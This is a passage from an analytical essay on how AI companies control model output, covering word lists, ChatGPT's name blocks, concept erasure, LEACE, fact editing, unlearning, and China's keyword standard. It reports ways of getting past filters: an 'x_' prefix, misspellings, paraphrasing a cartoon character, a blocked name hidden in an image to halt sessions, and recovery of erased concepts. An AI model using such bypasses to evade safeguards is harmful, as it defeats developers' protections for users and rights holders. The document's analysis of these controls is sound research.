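The ordinary words on the list annoyed users for longer. In the GitHub forum thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user reported that Copilot stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because GitHub had not documented it. The user guessed that GitHub was embarrassed by what a model trained on biased data might write about gender. A fashion industry worker replied that age and gender are basic categories there and "entirely apolitical". Another reply suggested putting "x_" in front of the word, so honest users were sharing the kind of workaround that spammers use to evade filters. The block seems to have affected only code completion, not Copilot's chat window.

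This evidence of side effects reflects poorly on GitHub. The list disabled Copilot for a whole line of work, and someone who read the entries with a clothing retailer's database in mind would have foreseen this.

The list of blocked words is poor evidence that GitHub couldn't build a better filter. By December 2023, the GitHub Copilot Trust Center described an AI-based system that blocked insecure code, a problem that Dolan-Gavitt and his colleagues had also exposed. GitHub could evidently put a more capable filter on Copilot's output when it thought the problem deserved one. Helping programmers who needed the word "gender" may just have been a low priority.

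### The names that ended a conversation

OpenAI cannot cite lack of access in the same way, because it owns the model behind ChatGPT. In late November 2024, users noticed that whenever the name "David Mayer" came up, the chatbot broke off, displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Over the following days, they found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

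Disguising the name did not help. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes a prompt that asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, which produced the same error. The prompt did not contain the name, so something must have caught it in the answer, after the model had worked it out and started to write it. A model trained to refuse would have declined in its own words.

*Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Its reporter found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, or in the Playground, a site where developers test them. Willison (2024), in a blog note of the same title, also places the fault only in the consumer apps. If OpenAI had trained its models to avoid discussing these people, developers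 would have encountered the same problem. The block was therefore in the product, and the models could presumably still produce false claims about Brian Hood for developers using the API.

The filter blocked the name David Mayer whichever person it referred to, and whether or not the text was libellous. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class register. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that the filter could also be used to disrupt someone else's session. He put "David Mayer" in barely legible type into a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, leaving the user with no idea why. Ars Technica points out that website owners could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from processing their pages.

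### Why those names?

The best-documented case is that of Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI a 28-day deadline. OpenAI agreed within that deadline, in April 2023, to filter out the false statements. About a month after the threat, a Techdirt commenter noticed that ChatGPT failed when Hood's name came up, and Ars Technica encountered the same problem in mid-2023.

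That timing makes a link very likely. It also suggests why OpenAI used a list. Twenty-eight days is very little time to retrain a large model and check that it no longer invents crimes for one man, but it is plenty to add his name to a filter. OpenAI had agreed to filter a set of false statements, but the filter blocked everything about him, including the true story of his whistleblowing.

For the other names the record is thinner.

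| Name | On record | Inferred by reporters or users |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue; OpenAI agreed to filter the false statements | His was the first name on the list |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him | His article led to the block |
| Guido Scorza, board member of Italy's data protection authority | Wrote about using European law to have his data deleted | The block was OpenAI's way of granting such a request |
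| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | Writes about AI regulation; has said he doesn't know why he is blocked | His writing, or a privacy request, led to it |
| David Faber, television journalist | No known complaint | He may have made a privacy request |
| David Mayer | OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake | Someone of that name made a privacy request |

Turley told 404 Media that he had not filed a lawsuit and that nobody had contacted him about the block. Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and ChatGPT responded normally. So a lawsuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a name to be blocked. 404 Media also tested whether the list came from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which cites work by both professors, but the names of other writers cited in that suit caused no errors.

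OpenAI told *The Guardian* only that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it was working on a fix. By then, ChatGPT could already output "David Mayer" again. The statement confirms that OpenAI had a mechanism for blocking names, and it suggests that software, not only a person, could add a name to it. A headline that Mind Matters reproduces calls the mechanism a privacy tool, and a commenter in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* took the *Guardian* report as indirect confirmation that privacy requests were the cause. The quoted words from OpenAI's spokesperson don't confirm either claim.

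The record is thin, and Techdirt accused Ars Technica of falsely claiming to know why ChatGPT blocked the names. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement, that it existed to stop false claims about people, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this. His case is good for Hood but weaker for the other names. In the article, he wrote only that they were "likely" blocked because of complaints, and a company's silence about people who have accused it of libel doesn't prove much.

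A later case fits his account. The cartoonist Ted Rall published a *Wall Street Journal* article in 2023 about ChatGPT libelling him. Rall wrote in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that by April 2025, a question about him produced the same error message. He had hoped OpenAI would fix the falsehoods, but he believes it was punishing a critic instead. Punishment is a poor explanation of the list as a whole, since OpenAI has far louder critics whose names don't trigger the error. But both Rall and Turley had objected to false statements, and OpenAI, if it was responding to them at all, did so by blocking their names.

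### Correcting a fact and blocking a name

European law has led to testimony on whether OpenAI preferred that approach or could do nothing else. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to ensure that the information they process about people is accurate, and it lets people demand that a company correct or delete false information about them.

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him, with his confirmation, as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused, saying correction was not possible. OpenAI said it could filter or block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking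 everything about him.

This is one party's account of the other's letter, but other sources give it some support. A year earlier, Italy's data protection authority had made OpenAI change its practices before ChatGPT could return to the country. According to the authority's statement, which VelvetMag (2023) quotes, OpenAI offered to delete information that people considered wrong but said it was technically unable, for the time being, to correct it. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes a similar finding by a taskforce of European regulators, that OpenAI steers people from correction towards erasure when the complexity of ChatGPT makes correction unfeasible. CPO Magazine notes that OpenAI's privacy policy invited correction requests but warned that "technical complexities" might prevent the company from carrying them out.

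The Italian statement is the most valuable of these because the authority had no reason to help noyb's case and because of its timing. In April 2023, OpenAI told the authority that it could not correct false statements about people, and in the same month it agreed to stop false statements about Hood. One would expect a company in that position to block his name.

OpenAI had a legal reason to say it couldn't comply. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, and a technically impossible step is hardly reasonable. But this defense was risky because it let noyb argue that a system unable to meet the law's requirements should not produce information about individuals at all. OpenAI may also have used "impossible" to mean too expensive to do for everyone who asks. Researchers were already publishing ways to edit single facts in a model's weights, with mixed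 success. A second model checking each answer could probably have blocked a sentence about Schrems's birthday and let the rest through, so the choice between blocking everything about him and blocking nothing was partly a limitation of the filter OpenAI had chosen.

Even with those caveats, the company's statement to a regulator that it cannot make the correction is much better evidence of weak control than the list of names. A company that could correct its model might still have blocked the names because a filter was cheaper. The statement rules out that explanation, unless the company was misleading the regulator.

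Whether OpenAI also lacked understanding is a separate question. It could explain in general terms why ChatGPT makes things up, because the model predicts likely words and can produce a plausible but false birthday as easily as a true one. Its reply to Schrems described factual accuracy as an area of active research, which was fair, since other developers' chatbots made things up too. Another part of noyb's complaint bears more directly on understanding. Schrems had asked what data about him OpenAI processed and where it came from, and OpenAI did not tell him. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, replied that a company can keep records of its training data. She is right, but those records would show only what the training data contained about Schrems. Tracing one wrong date back through the weights is much harder, and we can't tell from OpenAI's failure to answer whether it had tried.

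### The man who asked ChatGPT about himself

The second case concerned a false claim of murder, whereas the first concerned a birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it had his home town and number of sons right, and the age gap between his sons roughly right. When he complained, OpenAI sent a template reply. In March 2025, noyb took his case to the Norwegian regulator and asked it to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about him (noyb, 2025).

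noyb wanted the model itself changed and would not accept only a block on his name. Fine-tuning might well fix the answer to one question about one man, but ChatGPT could make the same kind of error about anyone on whom it has some information but too little, and OpenAI cannot run a separate repair for every private citizen in Europe. A general remedy would be to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or to let it look things up.

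OpenAI told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb accepts that the newer version, which searches the web, may be less likely to repeat the story, although the original conversation remains. So by 2025 OpenAI had some means of reducing such errors in general. This gave it more control, but not the ability to correct a particular fact on request, which Schrems had wanted.

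Both complaints are still open. The Austrian regulator first tried to settle the Schrems case. In June 2024, OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply about his data, which noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* describes as apparently still incomplete. The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, and reached the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's list of AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026. The Irish regulator has also led the Holmen case since June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending in November 2026.

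The regulator may not reach the technical question. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen argues that the first question is whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. If it doesn't, the duty of accuracy does not apply, and OpenAI will not have to show what it could have changed in the model.

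## Image generators: blocked prompts and concept erasure

In late 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, looked for faults in the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He had not helped build it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), he found that it produced violent and sexual images, told Microsoft in December and asked it to withdraw the product. Microsoft did not, and he wrote to US senators in January. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

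Some of the prompts were very mild. Nover's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* describes demons and monsters alongside terms related to abortion rights. By 8 March, days after the letter to Khan, the tool rejected "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", slang for cannabis. It also rejected the misspelling "pro choce", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

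Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reproduces the error message that revealed the mechanism to outsiders. According to the message, some words "may be automatically blocked at this time", and this sometimes happened to safe content by mistake. The filter also blocked a misspelling, so either somebody had typed it into the list or the filter allowed for near matches. Microsoft had good reason to consider misspellings, because users of its Designer tool had got past the filter partly by misspelling Taylor Swift's name. 404 Media had traced a fake nude image of her, which spread widely in 2024, to Designer.

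The tool had other controls besides the word list. When CNBC asked for children playing assassins with assault rifles, the tool replied that such an image was against its "ethical principles and Microsoft's policies", which reads like a refusal from a chat model. Windows Central's reporter typed "automobile accident" and got a refusal, then asked politely for an image of an automobile accident and got several. A list containing that phrase would have blocked both requests. CNBC could still produce crash scenes with pools of blood, and The Decoder reported that copyright problems with Disney characters remained.

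Microsoft had Jones's report for three months, but blocked phrases including "pro choice" and "pro life" within days of his going public. This timing suggests a lack of urgency more than a lack of technique. The choice of phrases also looks hurried, since neither of these describes violence. The block stopped campaigners on both sides from making ordinary posters and did nothing about the model's tendency to add unrequested gore.

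That model was OpenAI's DALL-E 3. HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue* reports that Jones had posted an open letter asking OpenAI to take it down, and that Microsoft's legal department told him to remove the post. As a close partner of OpenAI, Microsoft may have had more access to the model than most deployers. But it could have withdrawn the product, as Jones had asked, without any access to the weights. Google had suspended its image generator weeks earlier.

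### The dispute over Sora 2

OpenAI made Sora 2, so it had access to the model. When it released the video generator at the end of September 2025, rights holders had to opt out if they did not want their characters in it. Users promptly made videos of Pikachu shoplifting and SpongeBob at a Nazi rally. OpenAI then reversed the rule and required owners to agree before their characters could be used. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promising rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters".

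The new blocks stopped too many prompts but still missed some they were meant to catch. About a week after launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without a violation error. 404 Media's tester got what looked like a clip from the cartoon *American Dad* by describing the father's blue suit and big chin instead of giving the title.

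eWeek's *Sora 2 Can Generate Pikachu and Other Copyrighted Characters* argued that OpenAI was probably honouring opt-outs by blocking outputs, because it had begun asking studios only about a week before launch and could hardly have retrained the model in that time. This is a good argument about timing. 404 Media's stronger claim, that only retraining would really stop the infringement, is the reporter's own, and the article cites no expert for it. Research on image generators suggests that it is too gloomy about the alternatives and too hopeful about retraining.

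### How erasure works in a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. It starts from random static, predicts how much of it is noise, subtracts some of that and repeats, often about fifty times, until a picture is left. At each step it makes one prediction that takes account of the prompt and another that ignores it. Write ε(*x*, *c*) for the noise it predicts in a half-finished picture *x* given the prompt *c*, and ε(*x*) for the noise it predicts without a prompt. The difference between them is the prompt's contribution, which the generator exaggerates:

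noise estimate = ε(*x*) + α [ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)], with α greater than 1

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reversed the sign of that contribution and trained the reversal into the weights. They worked on Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights are public, and made two copies, one of which they kept frozen. To erase Van Gogh's style, for example, the training repeats these steps:

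1. The copy in training starts to draw from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway, which yields a half-finished picture *x*.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in *x* with the prompt and again without it.
3. The program combines those predictions into a target: ε(*x*) − η [ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)], where η sets the strength of the erasure.
4. A small change to the weights brings the trained copy's own prediction for "Van Gogh" closer to the target.

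For a single number in the picture, the frozen copy might predict noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The prompt contributes 0.3, so ordinary generation with α = 7.5 uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the edited model still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, generation now uses 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05. The words "Van Gogh" have as strong an effect as before, but they now steer the picture away from his style.

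To erase a concept such as a style, the developer needs the model's weights and a name for the concept, but doesn't need example pictures or to know how the network represents it. A thousand small updates to the weights are enough. By comparison, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

Gandikota and colleagues compared the models on 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's pictures, 417 of Stable Diffusion 2.0's and 134 of the edited model's. The 2.0 model may differ from the original in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. It does show that after a very expensive clean-up of the training data, a model can still produce about half as many of these pictures as the original.

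The choice of weights to train also matters. Cross-attention layers connect the picture to the words of the prompt, so training only those layers ties the erasure to the concept's name. The researchers recommend this for an artist's style because it barely affects other styles. For nudity they trained the remaining layers, since nudity has to disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The gore in Copilot Designer was a similar problem. An erasure tied to a name has much the same gap as a list of blocked names, and the description of the man with the blue suit and big chin might well get past both.

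Stronger erasure removes more of the unwanted concept but does more damage to the model's other output. The last column below shows how much less often an image classifier recognised ordinary objects in the edited model's images.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Fall in recognition of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing a whole class of object harmed the model's other pictures even more. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one class erased. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but its recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Recognition of the other classes was lowest, at 49.4%, in the model with French horns erased. Erasing churches mostly removed their crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church 54.2% of the time.

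By March 2024, concept erasure, a deeper control than prompt filtering, had been public for a year for anyone with the weights, but it would have suited Copilot Designer badly. The fault was the link between "pro choice" and demons, and erasing either concept would have been a clumsy way to remove it, because people have legitimate uses for each, such as drawing demons at Halloween or putting "pro choice" on a poster.

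To use concept erasure in Sora 2, OpenAI would have had to erase a great many characters from one model, and erasing a single object had lowered Stable Diffusion's score on the other objects by 15 percentage points. OpenAI also wanted owners to be able to opt in. A company can take a character's name off a blocklist the day it signs a licence, but it would have to train an erased character back into the model. A developer who understood erasure well could therefore still have chosen a filter.

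### Gone, or only avoided?

Researchers have often recovered material that erasure had supposedly removed from image generators and language models. Gandikota and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they called their erasure permanent and wrote that users could not get around it even with access to the weights.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani, Gandikota and colleagues (2025) distinguish avoidance, in which the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept although the model could still draw it, from destruction, in which the model can hardly draw it at all. An ordinary prompt does not reveal which has happened. A model that avoids dogs responds to "a dog" with a coherent picture of something else, but even an unedited model produces a coherent picture from gibberish, so a model that has lost the concept could do the same.

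They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, on ten kinds of object and three art styles, and searched in several ways for remaining traces of the erased concepts. The table gives the results of one search for five of the methods. ESD-x applies Gandikota's method to the layers that take input from the prompt, and ESD-u applies it to the rest. UCE uses a formula to change layers that take input from the prompt, STEREO trains against prompts that bring the concept back, and gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely.

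| Method | Concept appears after a plain prompt | Concept appears in a search for leftovers | Unrelated concepts recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods would have passed a test that used only plain prompts. The methods that came closest to destroying the concept also did the most harm to the generator's ability to draw unrelated things, and a generator that draws those recognisably only about half the time would be hard to sell. Even STEREO, which did well in this search, let the concept return in another search.

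The images that replaced the erased concept were another clue. After erasure by gradient ascent, the model tended to produce one consistent substitute, as if the prompt still pointed to the same place and the model drew the nearest thing left there. Substitutes varied more after erasure by ESD, which is consistent with the prompt no longer pointing anywhere in particular. Lu and colleagues warn that this sign can mislead, because avoidance sometimes produces a consistent substitute too.

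An avoided concept is a little like the missing gorilla label in Google Photos, because the output is gone but the ability behind it may remain. Making a model avoid a concept is a deeper control than a word list because it changes the model's weights. But a developer can do this by running published code with the concept's name typed in, which demonstrates very little understanding of the model.

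### A stricter standard: linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023) defines a concept as erased if no linear classifier can predict it from the activations better than a constant guess would. Linear classifiers, like the simplest probes, use a weighted sum of the activations. The paper proves that a concept is erased in this sense exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every class, such as harmful and harmless prompts.

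One direction follows from the convexity of the standard penalties for wrong predictions. A linear classifier's average score on the harmful prompts equals its score at their average point. Convexity means that the average penalty for a set of scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. The classifier therefore does no better than if every prompt sat at the average of its class. If the class averages coincide, it does no better than a classifier that gives every prompt the same score.

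To make them coincide, LEACE changes each activation vector *x* to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector. Of all the edits that multiply by a matrix, add a constant and meet the condition, this one moves the vectors least in average squared distance.

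An invented model with only two activations shows what happens. Suppose four equally common prompts produce these values:

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Harmful | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Harmless | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Before the edit, the harmful prompts average (1, 0) and the harmless ones (−1, 0). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. For these four points, the formula simplifies to subtracting that score from the first number, which makes both averages (0, 0). Setting the first number to zero would also equalise the averages, but it would move the points by an average squared distance of 2 instead of 1.

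Harmful and harmless points usually don't end up in the same places, as they do in this example, so a classifier may still be able to tell them apart. Suppose the harmful prompts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups already have the same average, so LEACE would not move the points. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and a neural network can easily learn a rule like that. *LEACE* partly answers this problem by noting that networks seem to encode many features along straight directions, so linear methods may be enough in practice, particularly when applied at every layer.

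Even a linear score can keep some information, because equal average scores for harmful and harmless prompts do not rule out a useful ranking (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). If four harmful prompts score 1, 1, 1 and −3 while every harmless one scores 0, both averages are 0, yet a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one three times out of four. The same paper notes that, for a concept with two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction. In a layer with 4,096 activations, at least 4,095 directions remain.

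Like a probe, LEACE requires activations and labelled examples but no theory of what the model does with those activations. Erasure is also a poor substitute for many keyword filters. A chatbot with no trace of poisoning in its activations would be unable to warn the owner whose dog had eaten rat poison, or to recognise that it should refuse the request about the neighbour's dog.

### Finding a fact and changing it

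The people who complained to noyb about ChatGPT wanted particular statements removed from a language model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a developer should first find where a model stores a fact and then edit it there. The tests used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

The researchers used a method called causal tracing to locate facts. In their example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. The probability falls to 0.001 after they add random noise to the words "Space Needle". They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers carried the information. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to write a false fact into a chosen layer, such as that the Autonomous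 University of Madrid is in Sweden, and measured how well the edit worked.

Knowing where a fact was located gave almost no help in choosing where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. At the layer ROME normally edits, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13).

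This comparison is a little lopsided because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left few failures for location to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Layer choice explained much less there, 58.5% on average across all the conditions, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to. They concluded that understanding a model's mechanism better may not always help anyone change its behaviour. That weakens a part of the critics' inference that looks like common sense.

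Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a model's behaviour comes from. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (small components that pass information between words) as the source of its truthfulness, partly because editing them made its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at those heads and found that it worked about as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. But the best edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked about as well too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them did as well. A successful edit therefore shows that a developer can control an output, but gives little evidence that they know where the behaviour comes from.

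Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a more hopeful reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They confirmed that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and argued that this is because it looks for components that affect the final answer, which may only be putting into words a fact that the model looked up earlier. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they searched instead for the layers that look up the fact, such as those where an athlete's name first becomes associated with basketball. Edits to these layers held up better when the question changed to multiple choice and when the model received further training, and they had fewer side effects.

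None of these researchers could check whether they had found the right location, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the locations themselves. They invented 1,200 people with email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences, and divided them into six groups. They then trained two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, further on these details, letting each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Finally, they tested whether unlearning methods could remove three groups' details while keeping those of the other three.

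The best current methods did well when judged only by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface. When Boglioni and colleagues told a simple method which weights stored the details, it erased them thoroughly and they were much harder to recover. Their models are artificial, since ordinary training does not confine a person's phone number to a known set of weights, but the experiment shows that location can matter a great deal.

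The findings are compatible if changing an answer and removing the knowledge behind it are separate tasks. Hase, Wang and their colleagues mostly measured changes to answers, which can be made by editing many different places in the network. Removing the knowledge seems to require editing the right place, and no developer can reliably find that place for a fact learned in ordinary training. If a regulator ordered OpenAI to delete what its model had learned about Schrems's birthday, a correct reply from ChatGPT afterwards would not prove that OpenAI had deleted it.

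Some of the difficulty comes from the model rather than the developer's technique. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With each algorithm, models whose representations overlapped less could forget the target with less harm to everything else. Two equally competent developers could therefore get different results from the same procedure.

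### A word list before training

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did so for knowledge related to biological weapons, and the first stage of their filter was a word list. They used a language model to compile the list from 24,453 scientific documents. Any training document with two or more listed terms went to a trained classifier, which determined whether it was discarded. About 92% of documents passed the word list, so the slower classifier processed only the rest and used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

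The team, from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, knew other methods, and one member, Stella Biderman, had also worked on LEACE. They used a word list because matching words takes little compute, even across hundreds of millions of documents. For their strictest version, they switched off the classifier and discarded every document the list caught, 8.42% of those in the main phase of training.

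Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them with harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Many of these questions can be answered without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In another version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

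The gap in the filtered models' knowledge also persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific text. The safeguards added to finished models for comparison withstood less than a tenth as much. One of them, circuit breakers, stopped working even after further training on unrelated text. A word list, though a crude tool, had helped produce one of the more durable changes to a model's knowledge measured so far.

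The harm to other kinds of text is less certain. The list used to clean the C4 corpus removed a similar share of documents, and its damage to minority dialects was easy to miss. O'Brien and colleagues used far more specific terms, which should help, but they tested knowledge, reading and common sense, not dialect.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied later. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breakers mostly did not. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, although no combination withstood every attack. Further training on deliberately false biology showed no convincing benefit, and the models' scores on the dangerous topics sometimes went up.

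A developer has to do this kind of filtering before training, so it must already know what to leave out. Microsoft learned about the demon images from an engineer's spare-time tests when the product was already on sale, and OpenAI was still asking studios about their characters in the week before Sora 2 came out.

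## Chinese chatbots and the national standard on keyword libraries

OpenAI blocked names in ChatGPT after people complained, but a company launching a chatbot in China must have its filters ready before launch. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe how the state delegates censorship to companies, which police their own products under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency can fine companies or shut them down. A service that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to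 CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

### Requirements and reference figures

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, turns these general duties into criteria an assessor can check. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support the registration that providers must complete.

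Providers must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type, and set rules for suspending people who keep entering forbidden material. When a model runs on a phone or another device, a module on that device must review the model's output with "technologies such as keyword libraries", and the provider must update the library regularly whenever the device is online. Providers must also filter all training data before use, and keywords are one suggested method.

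It isn't clear that a provider needs a keyword list. The phrase "keywords, classification models, and other means" seems to require all of them, but the appendix on assessment mentions keywords and classifiers only as examples of adequate measures for checking user input. A company with a good classifier and no list might therefore pass.

The much larger figures are in the same appendix, which is labeled "for reference". It describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly and covering 17 risks. Each of eight risks, such as subversion, separatism and obscenity, needs at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so the provider can choose which risks most of the words cover. The library is meant as preparation for an assessment in which testers search samples of training data and model answers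 for forbidden content. The appendix doesn't require a company to check its users' messages against the same 10,000 words. But a company that already maintains such a list can use it as an input filter with almost no extra work, and many probably do.

Most of this was already in the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released in February 2024.

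| Provision | February 2024 document | Standard in force since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Check user input with keywords, classifiers and other means | Required | Required |
| Keyword library | Required, in the main text | For reference, in an appendix |
| At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | Recommended | For reference |
| Suspend users | After three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day | After a number the provider sets and announces |
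| Review output on devices with tools such as keyword libraries | Not covered | Required |
| At least 90% acceptable answers from the model itself | Required | Required |
| Refuse at least 95% of one set of test questions and at most 5% of another | Required | For reference |

In the 2024 document, missing a recommended figure did not affect the overall verdict. A provider could also depart from a requirement if it explained its alternative and proved that it was equally safe, although the assessment would still record that item as "does not conform". A company with 6,000 keywords, or with a better tool than keywords, could therefore still pass.

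### Control of the model itself

The standard also requires at least 90% of a model's answers to test questions to be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a provider can't pass by putting a strict filter behind an unsafe model. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety data to reach the threshold, and retesting after each change. For backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), it suggests further fine-tuning or machine unlearning.

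The reference method starts with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which testers draw at least 1,000. Two more banks contain at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers put at least 300 from each to the model, which should refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't train its model to refuse everything about China.

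This protection against overcautious models may have a gap. The appendix tells assessors to test "the model's refusal behavior". If they take that literally and test the model without the filters, a word list that blocks harmless questions won't count against the provider.

A model can meet the 90% threshold and still give many forbidden answers that a filter could catch. If users asked a service 100,000 questions a day like those in the test bank, a model that only just passed would give 10,000 forbidden answers. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave 500. The people who set the threshold are unlikely to have expected training alone to be enough.

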